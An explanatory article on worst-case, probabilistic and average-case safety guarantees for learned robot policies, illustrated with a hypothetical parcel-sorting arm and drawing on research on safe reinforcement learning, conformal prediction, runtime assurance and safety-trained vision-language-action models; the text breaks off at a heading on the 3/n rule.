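# Worst-case and average-case safety guarantees for learned robot policies, and how layers of protection combine them

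## Learned robot policies and the language of safety claims

A robot policy is the function that maps what a robot senses, and any instruction it has received, to the robot's next action. In a learned policy, this function is a neural network. A training procedure adjusts the network's millions or billions of numbers until its output matches examples or earns a high score, so no programmer writes its rules. With enough training and testing, such a policy will usually behave safely. But safe behavior in most cases does not limit what the policy does in the worst case, and a robot that works beside people all year will meet many unusual cases. Engineers therefore try to prove or measure things about the policy itself, and they also surround it with stops, fences, checking software and backup systems to keep a bad action from harming anyone.

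In this hypothetical example, a robot arm sorts parcels under a learned policy. A worker shares the station and comes within the arm's reach 200 times a day to free a jam or take out a torn box. Over 250 working days, that makes 50,000 approaches a year. The figures are round, but the setup is ordinary.

### Fixed programs and learned policies

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, uses the standards organisation ISO's definition of an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". In a classical installation, an engineer enters the positions, speeds and order of the moves, and the arm repeats them throughout the shift. Because the arm's path can be worked out beforehand, people can fence off the space it will move through. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories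 Globally*, published in September 2026, factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, installed more than 600,000 new ones that year, and were expected to install 655,000 in 2026.

A fixed program suits a weld on a car door, which is in the same place every time, but it handles a heap of mixed parcels badly because nobody can list in advance every way boxes, bags and tubes may lie on top of each other. A learned policy instead chooses each action based on the current camera image. *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics* (2026), a survey of training data, writes this as aₜ = π(oₜ, ℓ), where π is the policy, oₜ is the observation at time t, ℓ is an instruction such as "heavy boxes to the left belt", and aₜ is the resulting action, such as a small movement of the gripper.

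Many learned robot policies return exactly the same output whenever they receive the same input, though some draw random numbers when choosing an action. A Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in the summer of 2026 is therefore slightly inaccurate in calling traditional industrial robots "deterministic" and humanoids that run on AI "probabilistic". A traditional robot has a written response to each of a short list of situations. A learned policy instead takes images as input, practically no two of which are identical, and nobody can tell from reading the program how it will respond to a new one. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that hazards have also become harder to specify. Classical robot safety assumes constraints that an engineer can fix in advance, such as the outline of an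 obstacle, whereas robots built on large pretrained networks work in open-ended settings where what counts as a hazard depends on the context.

### How training produces a policy

Training usually starts with imitation learning. A person steers the arm by remote control through many sorts while a computer records each observation and the action the person chose. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, then adjusts the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the sum of −log π(a | o, ℓ) over all the recorded pairs, where π(a | o, ℓ) is the probability the network gives to action a.

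A handful of rare situations adds little to that sum, so a network can reach an excellent total and still act recklessly in them. Demonstrators do not normally hit people, and Kim and colleagues note that real-world datasets rarely contain catastrophic failures, which leaves the situations that matter most for safety with the least data.

Reinforcement learning trains a robot using a score instead of recordings of a person. The robot, or a simulation of it, tries actions and receives a reward, such as points for putting a parcel in the right bin and a deduction for dropping one. Training shifts the network towards actions that earned more than expected. An engineer can include a penalty for coming too near a person, but training still maximises the average reward, so a steady gain from working faster can outweigh a rare penalty.

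The most ambitious learned policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and output robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 89 works in the field. Builders start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the web, and train it further on robot data. π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of teleoperated robot data, and GR00T N1.7 drew on 20,000 hours of first-person video filmed by people. Most recent models have between 3 and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) describes a second stage of training, on a smaller and cleaner dataset, that fits the model to one robot or task. Reinforcement learning can follow. RECAP, a method covered in Kadam and Parsa's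 survey, learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert interventions. On the hardest of its tasks, which included laundry folding and box assembly, it more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. That rate counts botched tasks, so a reduction doesn't necessarily mean that the robot endangered people less often.

VLAs can also be slow to react to people nearby, because many of them compute only a few times a second. The motors need tens of commands a second, so the network usually outputs a chunk of several future actions at once. If a chunk lasts half a second and the gripper moves at one metre a second, the gripper can travel half a metre based on an old image. If a person's hand enters the space in the meantime, the robot's motion may not change until the next computation.

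### The closed loop

A policy, its robot and their surroundings form a closed loop, in which each action changes what the policy senses next. Suppose the parcel arm grips a box two centimetres off centre, so that the box hangs at a tilt and its label is hidden. Few demonstrations contain that view, because the demonstrator gripped boxes properly. The policy's next action is therefore a worse guess, and it may leave the box swinging out over the edge of the belt. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the wider field, uses the same example, a misaligned grasp, and concludes that a low imitation error does not guarantee success in the closed loop.

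In ordinary machine learning, a program's mistakes do not affect its later inputs. Mislabelling one photograph, for example, does not change the next. The theory usually assumes that training examples and later inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that imitation learning often breaks this assumption, because the policy's own behaviour determines which inputs it receives.

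Suppose the network chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step while the scene is familiar, and the task takes T steps. If mistakes had no after-effects, the expected number of wrong actions would be εT. In the worst case, the first mistake leads to a scene outside the training data, and every later action is wrong too. A first mistake at step t then means that all T − t + 1 actions from that step onward are wrong, and summing over t gives an expected total of roughly εT²/2. With T = 100 and ε = 1 in 1,000, the expected number of wrong actions per task rises from 0.1 to about 5.

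*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) confirms that the error of behaviour cloning grows with the square of T in the worst case. It attributes cloning's frequent success in practice to easier tasks, where plenty of data and a sufficiently flexible network drive ε towards zero, leaving little error to compound. It also finds that the benchmarks in the imitation-learning literature of the time were all easy in this sense, so a good score on them was poor evidence about compounding errors. Benchmark scores may have a similar limitation for VLAs. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with near-perfect scores fail after small changes to the scene.

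To reduce drift, an expert can supply corrections for the states that the policy actually visits, and the policy can be retrained with them included. However, nobody can collect demonstrations for every possible situation. Action chunks also help, because a policy that decides less often has fewer chances to drift, but they make the robot slower to react to a hand in its way.

### What a safety claim has to state

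"The parcel arm is safe" is not a claim that anyone can check. A checkable claim has four parts.

- The harm it excludes, for instance any motion faster than a quarter of a metre a second while the worker is within reach.
- The situations it covers: which parcels, what lighting, how many people, how large an error in the sensors.
- Its strength, which may be a statement about the typical outcome, an upper bound on a probability, or a proof that allows no exception.
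- The evidence behind it, such as test runs, a mathematical argument or years of records on a component.

Most loose claims about robot safety leave out one of these parts. Ten thousand clean test runs with cartons in daylight support a claim only about cartons in daylight, not about the night shift or the week when the depot takes on two extra people in reflective jackets. The first part needs the same care. Kim and colleagues distinguish physical safety (no collision, no excessive force) from the safety of decisions. Their example is a soft toy that a robot must not put on a hot stove, which it could do while staying within every limit on speed and distance. For the parcel arm, the harm in question is physical, so a proof about it would not cover whether a leaking drum of solvent belongs on the belt.

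### Demands, failure rates and the parcel arm

A demand is an occasion that calls for a protective function, such as a person entering the robot's reach. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that a system fails on a randomly chosen demand. Suppose for the moment that the parcel arm has no other protection, so that the policy itself must slow the arm and keep it clear whenever the worker comes near. Each approach is then a demand, and a pfd of 1 in 1,000 gives

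50,000 demands a year × 1/1,000 = 50 hazardous events a year.

A hazardous event here is a motion that is too fast or too close to the worker. It causes an injury only if the arm also hits the worker hard enough to hurt them. If one hazardous event in a hundred did so (an illustrative figure), the station would injure someone every two years.

| pfd | Hazardous events a year | On average |
|---|---|---|
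| 1 in 100 | 500 | two every working day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | one every working week |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | one every ten working weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | one every twenty years |

A policy that behaves correctly 99.9% of the time would look good on the floor. If its failures are independent, about 82 days in 100 pass without one. The words "randomly chosen" in the definition also matter, because the pfd is an average over a particular mix of approaches. It changes when the mix changes, even if nobody has modified the policy.

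Some faults create danger without a demand, as when a policy swings the arm off the belt while the worker is standing still within reach. A failure rate per hour is the better measure for these faults. For failures that do come with demands, multiplying the demands per hour by the pfd gives the hourly rate of hazardous events. The parcel arm gets 25 approaches an hour during an eight-hour day, so a pfd of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to 0.025 hazardous events an hour, or one every 40 hours on average.

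The number of failures grows with the size of the fleet. Boston Dynamics says its box-unloading robot, Stretch, handles about 800,000 cases a week across its worldwide fleet, according to *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). At that rate, a fault that affected one case in a million would occur about 40 times a year, whether the controller was learned or programmed.

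A safe state is a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm. For the parcel arm, that means standing still with the brakes on. A safe state is harder to find for a two-legged robot, which may fall on somebody if it loses power. A layer is a protective measure meant to prevent harm when the measures before it have failed. For example, a light beam that stops the arm when a person crosses it would be a layer behind the policy, with its own pfd.

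For decades, protecting people from robots depended mostly on fences, and the matter is pressing in 2026 because robots with learned policies are starting to work without them. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* puts worldwide sales of full-size humanoids in 2025 at about 7,000 and adds that most current applications are specialised and often need a remote human operator. Many of the buyers were research institutions or companies seeking training data, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Global Times reported that China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, though production figures don't measure how many robots are in use. The logistics company GXO aims to put up to 1,000 humanoids from the maker Apptronik into warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according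 to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). In the summer of 2026, Mint described robots from Agility Robotics still working inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. That September the company presented Digit 5, a 129-kilogram humanoid with a separate safety controller, meant to share the floor with people without fencing. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* gives the first half of 2027 for early access and the end of that year for general sale. Agility counts more than 65,000 operating hours for its earlier models, according to Clubic's *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde conçu pour travailler*, but the robots worked those hours behind barriers, so the figure is weak evidence for any claim about the safety of a person standing next to the machine.

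## Average-case, probabilistic and worst-case guarantees

A year of shifts without a failure would support an average-case claim about the parcel arm, which is a statement about the mean or typical outcome over a stated distribution of situations. A probabilistic guarantee is a proven or statistically supported upper bound on the probability of a failure under a stated distribution. A worst-case guarantee is a proof that no failure occurs in any situation within a stated set, however unlikely. In papers, "provably safe" can refer to any of several formulas, and the differences between them determine whether the proof is of much use to a person standing next to the arm.

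### Five formulas

Let xₜ be the state of the closed loop at step t, meaning the positions and speeds of the arm, the parcels and the worker. The next state depends on the current state, the policy's action and a disturbance wₜ, which covers everything the policy doesn't control, such as a slipping box or the worker's next movement. Each step has a cost, which is zero if the arm stays within its safety limits and positive otherwise. C is the sum of these costs over a shift.

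| Guarantee | Formula | Meaning for the parcel arm |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded expected cost | E[C] ≤ d | The average shift costs at most d |
| Chance constraint | P(C > 0) ≤ ε | At most a fraction ε of shifts contains a violation |
| Conditional value at risk | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d | The worst fraction 1 − α of shifts costs at most d on average |
| Safety with probability one | P(C > 0) = 0 | Violations have no probability |
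| Robust safety | C = 0 for every start in X₀ and every sequence of disturbances in W | No allowed start or disturbance leads to a violation |

The limit on expected cost comes from the constrained Markov decision process, the usual setting for reinforcement learning with safety limits. In a Markov decision process, the present state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The constrained version trains a policy to maximise expected reward subject to E[C] ≤ d. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the resulting policies meet this limit in expectation but may still visit unsafe states. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) place this kind of limit on the lowest of three levels, where a method only encourages safety, with chance constraints on the middle level and hard constraints on the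 top one.

A chance constraint can apply to a single step or to a whole run. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the whole-run version, defining a policy as ε-safe if, from every permitted starting state, the entire trajectory stays within the limits with probability at least 1 − ε. This single guarantee is worst-case over starting states and probabilistic over disturbances and sensor noise.

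Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, measures how bad the bad shifts are. With α = 99%, it is the mean cost of the worst 1% of shifts. In symbols,

CVaR_α(C) = the minimum over η of η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / (1 − α).

The minimizing η is the cost at which the worst 1% begins, and the second term adds the average excess above it.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines safety with probability one as a requirement that the total cost stay at or below an allowance ξ with probability one. Unless ξ is zero, a policy that meets this requirement may still do some harm on every run.

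Robust safety involves no probability. For example, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes a procedure that alters a learned neural-network controller and then either certifies it or returns "unknown". A certificate means that no trajectory from a stated set of starting states enters a stated unsafe set during the first H control steps, or ever, if H is infinite.

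### Which guarantee implies which

If real disturbances always fall within W and every shift starts within X₀, then robust safety implies safety with probability one. Safety with probability one in turn implies the chance constraint for every ε and the limits on CVaR and expected cost. None of these implications holds in reverse.

A chance constraint with a required probability of one is nearly the same as a hard constraint, and Brunke and colleagues treat the two as identical. The constraints differ because an event can have probability zero under a model and still happen. If the model of the worker gives falls probability zero, a policy that strikes anyone who falls counts as safe with probability one under that model. That policy cannot meet a robust guarantee whose W includes falls.

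A limit of d on CVaR is stronger than the same limit on expected cost, because the average cost of the worst shifts is at least the average cost of all shifts. It also implies that at most a fraction 1 − α of shifts have a cost above d, because if more did, the worst fraction 1 − α would average more than d. As α approaches one, CVaR approaches the highest cost that has nonzero probability under the model.

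Expected-cost and chance constraints don't generally imply each other, but a suitable cost links them. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and each safe step has a cost of 0, C counts the unsafe steps, and the probability of at least one can't exceed the expected number. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this bound. Over T + 1 steps, it assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one. A run with N unsafe states then has a total cost of N − δ. If the expected total is at most zero, then E[N] ≤ δ, and therefore P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ.

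A chance constraint does not guarantee an equally small expected number of unsafe steps. A policy that goes wrong in one run in a thousand, and then stays unsafe for 500 steps, satisfies a chance constraint of 1 in 1,000 but has an expected count of 0.5. Reinforcement learning also usually discounts later costs by a factor γ per step, and over a run of T steps the chance constraint can then be exceeded by an amount of order δT(1 − γ). For an hour at ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, T(1 − γ) is 360, so the bound is useless. A tighter constraint restores the bound, but over a run that long it leaves any policy almost no allowance for unsafe steps.

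### Frequent bumps and a rare crush

Suppose the depot scores a light bump as 1 and a crushed hand as 1,000. Under one policy, the arm lightly bumps the worker once in ten shifts. Under another, it never bumps anyone but crushes a hand once in 10,000 shifts.

| Measure | Policy that bumps | Policy that crushes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per shift | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Shifts with any harmful contact | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
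| CVaR at α = 99% | 1 | 10 |
| CVaR at α = 99.99% | 1 | 1,000 |

The two policies have the same expected cost, and a chance constraint on any contact favours the one that crushes. CVaR ranks that policy as worse, as most people would, and the gap widens as α rises. A single station would see a crush about once in 40 years, so its records would probably never show the problem, but 400 such stations would see about ten a year.

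The CVaR figures still depend on someone's judgement that one crush is as bad as a thousand bumps. It is more honest to set separate limits, with an average or chance limit for bumps and a much stricter requirement for crushes. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) similarly recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic and soft ones where the system can recover. However, hard constraints need accurate models and make the robot more cautious than it usually has to be.

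### From one step to an hour

A policy that is very likely to be safe at each step can still be likely to commit a violation within an hour. At ten steps a second, a policy takes 36,000 steps an hour. If each step is safe with probability 0.9999 and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in that hour is 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 97%.

Real violations aren't independent, because in a closed loop one mistake tends to lead to more. If violations came in bursts of 36 steps, the expected number would still be 3.6 an hour, but a burst would occur only once every ten hours, and the chance of at least one violation in an hour would fall to about 10%. A per-step figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how violations cluster.

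By the union bound, the probability of at least one violation is no greater than the sum of the per-step probabilities, however the steps depend on one another. If the steps share the risk equally, keeping the hourly risk below 1% allows each step to contribute at most 0.01/36,000, or about 1 in 3.6 million. Goodall and Belardinelli prove their guarantee this way. They give each step t a tolerance εₜ and require the tolerances to add up to no more than ε. For a run with no fixed end, they suggest εₜ = ε/((t + 1)²π²), which keeps the sum below ε however long the run lasts. With ε = 1%, an arm that has run for an hour would have a tolerance of less than one in a trillion for its next step. The mathematics is sound, but a statistical model of a robot is unlikely to be accurate at that level.

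Another option is to stop the failure probability from compounding indefinitely. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026), each step succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, and the system needs at most K steps to reach a target set that it never leaves. The guaranteed probability of success is then (1 − ε)ᴷ, however long the system runs. With ε = 1 in 10,000 and K = 50, that is 99.5%. However, the parcel arm couldn't stay in such a set and still sort parcels. If each approach by the worker requires a new 50-step manoeuvre, the 0.5% failure probability applies every time, which allows up to 250 failures a year.

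### Conformal prediction and PAC bounds

Few of these probabilities are known in advance. Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a probability bound without assuming a shape for their distribution. Suppose a network predicts where the worker's hand will be in half a second. An engineer records 999 approaches not used to train the network, measures how far each prediction missed, and sorts the errors. If the 990th smallest error is 12 centimetres, the arm from then on stays at least 12 centimetres from each predicted position.

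The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the 999 recorded approaches and the next one would have been equally probable in any order. The next error is then equally likely to take any of the thousand ranks, so it has at least a 990 in 1,000 chance of being no larger than the 990th recorded error. The ball therefore contains the hand with probability at least 99%.

That probability covers two random draws, the recordings and the next approach. But the depot makes its recordings once and uses them all year. Depending on the set it happens to record, true coverage may be a few tenths of a percentage point above or below 99%. PAC (probably approximately correct) bounds treat the two draws separately. "Probably" refers to the confidence, 1 − β, that the recordings aren't misleading, and "approximately" refers to the failure probability, ε, that remains even then.

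*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies such a bound to a learned safe set. A network Vθ estimates the safety margin V of each state, with a positive value meaning safe. Because the estimate may be wrong, the method uses conformal prediction to find a correction δ such that, with confidence at least 1 − β,

P(V(x) ≤ 0, given that Vθ(x) > δ) ≤ ε.

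At most a fraction ε of the states whose estimated margin exceeds δ are unsafe. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) uses the same kind of bound and subtracts δ from the learned function, which shrinks the safe set. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) uses conformal prediction to decide when a system should switch from its ordinary controller to a learned safe policy, since neither the learned margins nor that policy is guaranteed to be correct.

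The fraction ε applies to states drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data, but a policy running in a closed loop visits states with different frequencies. If the shortest path to the left belt runs through one of the few bad states, the arm may pass through it a hundred times a day.

Readers can also easily misread which error the bound limits. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) discusses a failure detector conformally calibrated on successful runs. The calibration limits the rate of false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the detector notices a real failure, which is what most people would want from it. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) stresses that a conformal region contains a future sample with a set probability but may be far from the full reachable set, which is all the states the system could reach. The rare samples that fall outside the region can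 be far from it.

High average coverage also doesn't guarantee high coverage in each situation. Suppose the worker kneels to reach under the belt in 2% of approaches, and the network predicts kneeling people badly. If the ball contained the hand in every ordinary approach but only half of the kneeling ones, overall coverage would still be 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 99%. The hand would be outside the ball in 500 kneeling approaches a year.

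Calibrating on kneeling approaches alone would help if there were enough of them, but the 999 recordings contain only about 20. A 99% bound needs at least 99, because with fewer, even setting the limit at the largest recorded error does not guarantee 99% coverage. Calibrating separately also helps only with situations that someone identified in advance.

### When an opponent chooses the situation

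Every probabilistic guarantee assumes that situations arise by chance. Suppose a certain printed pattern on a box makes the network overlook a hand, and one box in a million carries it. Somebody who knows about the pattern can print it on every box, and the network will then fail on all of them. These boxes are also not exchangeable with the recorded ones, so guarantees that rely on exchangeability no longer hold.

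The opponent needn't be malicious, or even aware that he is searching for the policy's blind spot. A worker clearing jams under time pressure may discover that the arm doesn't slow down when he reaches in low from the left, and may start reaching in that way on purpose to avoid waiting.

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) uses worst-case analysis, modeling safety as a game between the controller and the disturbance. The controller acts to keep the system as far inside its limits as possible, and the disturbance acts to push it past them. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that ever occurs from state x under optimal play by both, and the safe set consists of the states where V(x) is at least zero. A controller that keeps the system safe against the worst-case disturbance also keeps it safe against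 any less harmful one, including random disturbances.

But the mathematical opponent can choose only from W, while a real attacker is not limited to it. *Physical AI* distinguishes safety, which limits physical risk, from security, which protects against deliberate compromise through a robot's inputs, data or models. If a proof for the parcel arm assumes the camera misplaces the worker by at most five centimetres, it does not cover an attack that uses a visual pattern to shift his apparent position by a metre.

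### A proof for walking people

Suppose an engineer proves that the parcel arm always stops before a person can reach it, assuming that nobody moves faster than 1.6 metres a second and that the arm stops within half a second of detecting someone. The arm therefore has to start braking when a person is still 0.8 metres outside its reach. If a visiting child runs towards it at four metres a second, the child covers two metres in that half second and could reach the arm before it stops. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply here because the child is moving faster than it assumes.

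In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) express this as a formula. A proof establishes an abstract guarantee about a model. That guarantee carries over to the real system only if the proof's assumptions also hold for that system and its surroundings. If they don't, the proof doesn't show what the system will do.

The chance that the assumptions fail is itself a probability, which makes even a worst-case guarantee partly probabilistic in use:

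P(failure) ≤ P(assumptions fail) + P(failure while the assumptions hold).

A worst-case proof makes the last term zero but does not change the first. If one approach in 10,000 breaks an assumption, up to five approaches a year fall outside the proof. A policy with no proof and a pfd of 1 in 10,000 would have the same bound.

The proof still has the advantage that the depot can measure how fast people move near the arm, and how large the camera's errors are, without waiting for accidents. Those measurements stay useful after an engineer retrains the network, although the proof itself may need repeating. But nobody can estimate the probability of breaking an unwritten assumption. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime protection. More than half of the labels they gave these assumptions concerned the mathematical model,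 and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were also rare. Human behaviour hardly appeared, perhaps partly because the survey left out research on human-machine interaction.

The engineer could assume less by allowing for people moving at four metres a second, which means braking when someone is two metres outside the arm's reach. The engineer could then also allow for cyclists, larger camera errors and slippery floors. Each addition makes the safe set smaller. With enough of them, the arm stands still whenever anyone is in the hall, and the depot switches the protection off or buys a fence. Fisac and colleagues describe the same dilemma, in which a generous bound on the disturbance can leave a small or even empty safe set, while a tight one may not cover the disturbances that actually occur.

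Li and colleagues add that fixed bounds often depend on an unstated probability. A proof that uses a limit of 1.6 metres a second is the same whether that limit covers 95% of people or 99.9999% of them.

### Joining the two analyses

Fisac and colleagues' framework was an early attempt to estimate how likely it is that the disturbance bound behind a worst-case guarantee is right. It uses flight data to learn how far a drone's real motion departs from a simple model. It does this with a Gaussian process, which gives both an estimate and its uncertainty at every state. In the experiments, the 95% interval at each state served as the disturbance bound. Worst-case analysis then computed the safe set, the states from which the drone can stay safe under any disturbance within that bound. During flight, the framework keeps updating the probability that the bound is right. The learned policy stays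 in control as long as the drone is inside the safe set and this probability is high enough. Otherwise, the framework applies a precomputed safe action.

A bound that is right with 95% probability at each state is much less likely to be right at all of them, for the same reason that per-step safety doesn't give per-hour safety. But the drone must cross certain surfaces of constant V to reach danger, and the bound only has to be correct all along one of them to keep it from crossing. If the safe action takes over once the probability that the bound is correct along at least one of these surfaces falls to a threshold γ₀, the framework gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever. That probability is a degree of belief under the Gaussian process, not a frequency over many flights, so it depends on the statistical model's assumptions.

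It was also hard to compute, because the numerical methods of the time could handle about 25 points of a surface together. The experiments therefore checked only whether the bound was probably right at the drone's current state, which gives no guarantee for the whole flight.

In one test, the team switched on a fan near the floor while a drone was practising height control. The bound allowed for unexplained accelerations of up to two metres per second squared, and the airflow exceeded what the model could account for. Without the check, the drone repeatedly hit the ground, even though it had a robust safe policy. With the check, it detected the mismatch and stayed out of the disturbed air. The result is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's exact state, and the fan's effect grew gradually as the drone descended, which left more time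 to react than a running child would. *Who Improves the Robot?* notes more generally that a restriction has to act before recovery becomes impossible, and that the guarantee doesn't cover abrupt changes beyond the assumed bounds.

Goodall and Belardinelli extend the idea by learning the whole motion model with Gaussian processes, and they report no safety violations on a set of control benchmarks. They still assume that the disturbance limits and sensor noise levels are known, and that a backup controller can keep the system inside a known set of states.

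*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) drops the assumption that the system knows its own state exactly. Its bound on the probability of failure includes errors in observation and in the decision to switch controllers. If both errors are zero, the bound reduces to the classical one for a system with a backup controller. The paper also proves that when the sensors can't distinguish two situations that call for different decisions, no software rule at runtime can reliably get both right. For example, a glove on the parcel belt may be empty or have a hand in it. If the two cases look the same on camera, the designers have to add another sensor, make the arm stop for every glove, or accept some probability of error.

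## What training and testing can show

Developers can train a policy to avoid harm and then run it many times to see how often harm still occurs. In the studies below, training cuts the rate of unsafe events by a large factor but leaves it well above zero. Testing can put an upper bound on the remaining rate, and how low that bound is depends mostly on how many trials the developers can run.

### Penalties and cost limits

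The simplest way to train for safety with reinforcement learning is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe event. The size of the penalty is hard to choose, because a gain in speed can outweigh a small penalty, but with a large one the arm learns to do very little.

Training with a limit on expected cost adjusts the penalty as it goes. Let J_R be the policy's expected reward, J_C its expected cost and b the cost the developers allow. Training searches for the policy that maximises

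J_R − λ(J_C − b),

and after each round it changes the penalty weight λ to λ + α(J_C − b), where α is a small step size and λ never drops below zero. As long as the policy costs more than b, the penalty grows. Once the cost falls below b, the penalty shrinks and training concentrates on the reward again. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this approach from adding a penalty afterwards or filtering actions during use.

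In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a VLA that moves a simulated robot through furnished rooms to find an object, pick one up, or do both. They counted five kinds of unsafe event, none of which involved a person. These included getting stuck in a corner, hitting an obstacle that had just left the camera's view, knocking over fragile things and touching a hot stove. Over the three tasks, the method led to 83.58% fewer unsafe events than FLaRe, which trains for task success alone, and a slightly higher success rate.

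The policy still caused unsafe events, partly because the training allowed them. The team set the cost limit, b, at 20% of the cost that FLaRe's policy had settled at, or about 2.3 per run for finding an object. A policy could meet that limit and still do something unsafe twice in every run. The policy also learned mainly about dangers it had met in training. When the team trained it in simple one-room scenes without the deliberately hazardous spots, its cost for finding an object was 5.0 instead of 1.9.

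In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) reran the safety-trained policies, with 160 to 200 runs per task. The table gives the mean cost per run.

| Task | FLaRe | SafeVLA, original test | SafeVLA, 2026 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Pick up an object | 7.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Find an object and pick it up | 43.4 | 8.1 | 3.5 |

The hardest task was also tested with slight disturbances to the robot's movements, like those worn motors might cause. The policy succeeded in 55% of the 688 runs, but only 29% of runs were both successful and free of safety violations. The success rate alone does not show that nearly half of the successful runs included at least one violation.

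A low penalty score for unsafe behavior can also mislead, because a parcel arm that stops halfway through its jobs has fewer chances to hit anyone. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that made the policy prefer actions with a wide safety margin. It reduced the penalty score by 36% to 88%, but success fell by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points and the runs got shorter.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) attributes many of the remaining violations to using expected cumulative cost, which the policy can trade against reward. Its method trains a second network to estimate from camera images whether the robot is in a region where it can stay safe. The policy is trained to maximise reward inside that region and to recover when it nears the edge. The reported cost is 57% lower on average, which is an improvement but still leaves 43% of the cost.

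### Safe demonstrations

Developers can also train a policy only on examples of safe behaviour. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 19,664 collision-free demonstrations with a motion planner and trained eight VLAs on them. They tested the models in simulation on four groups of physical tasks, including handing things to a person and reaching around a hand that holds an object. Each group had three levels of difficulty, with five tasks per level. They ran each task ten times with each of three random seeds, so each success rate is based on 150 runs. Any safety violation ended the run and counted as a failure.

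The best model, π0.5, succeeded in 35% to 89% of runs, depending on the group and level. Many of its failures were harmless, because the arm froze, wandered until time ran out or picked up the wrong bowl. But in the test with unfamiliar hands and objects, it collided in 10% of runs when trained on 500 demonstrations per task, and in 12.7% when trained on 50. Ten times as much safe data reduced collisions by only about a fifth. The motion planner, which received the exact positions of all objects, had no collisions.

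One likely reason is that collision-free demonstrations contain no examples of how to move away from a hand after drifting towards it. Cui and colleagues list the lack of unsafe examples in their training data as a limitation.

### Written rules

Some hazards are easier to describe in words than to score in a simulator. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) gives models a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language, to improve their judgement of what a robot may do. People can write the rules, or a model can generate and then amend them. Models agreed with human judgements more often after the rules were amended, as measured on ASIMOV, the paper's own benchmark of safety questions.

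Google DeepMind tests its robot models on ASIMOV. According to its first report on them, *Gemini Robotics* (2025), it further trained the Gemini Robotics-ER models, which reason about physical scenes, on questions of this kind. The score is the share of yes-or-no answers that match human judgments of safety. The Gemini Robotics-ER models did about as well as the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash on questions about images and on scenarios drawn from injury records. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which covers more injury scenarios and adds video and questions about physical limits.

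A good score on such questions is useful evidence about a model's judgement, but it does not measure the probability of failure on demand (pfd). A model can correctly answer that a gripper must not close on a hand, and the gripper may still close on one because the model's estimate of the hand's position is off by five centimetres. Google DeepMind's approach combines the model's judgement with lower-level collision-avoidance systems, which it triggers when needed.

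Penalties, demonstrations and rules all make safe actions more likely, but they do not make unsafe ones impossible. *VLSA* (2025) makes this criticism of safety training by reinforcement learning, arguing that such training treats safety as a soft objective and provides no explicit way to enforce a boundary while the robot is running. Without a proof, the only way to learn how reliably a trained policy acts safely is to count its failures.

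### The 3/n rule

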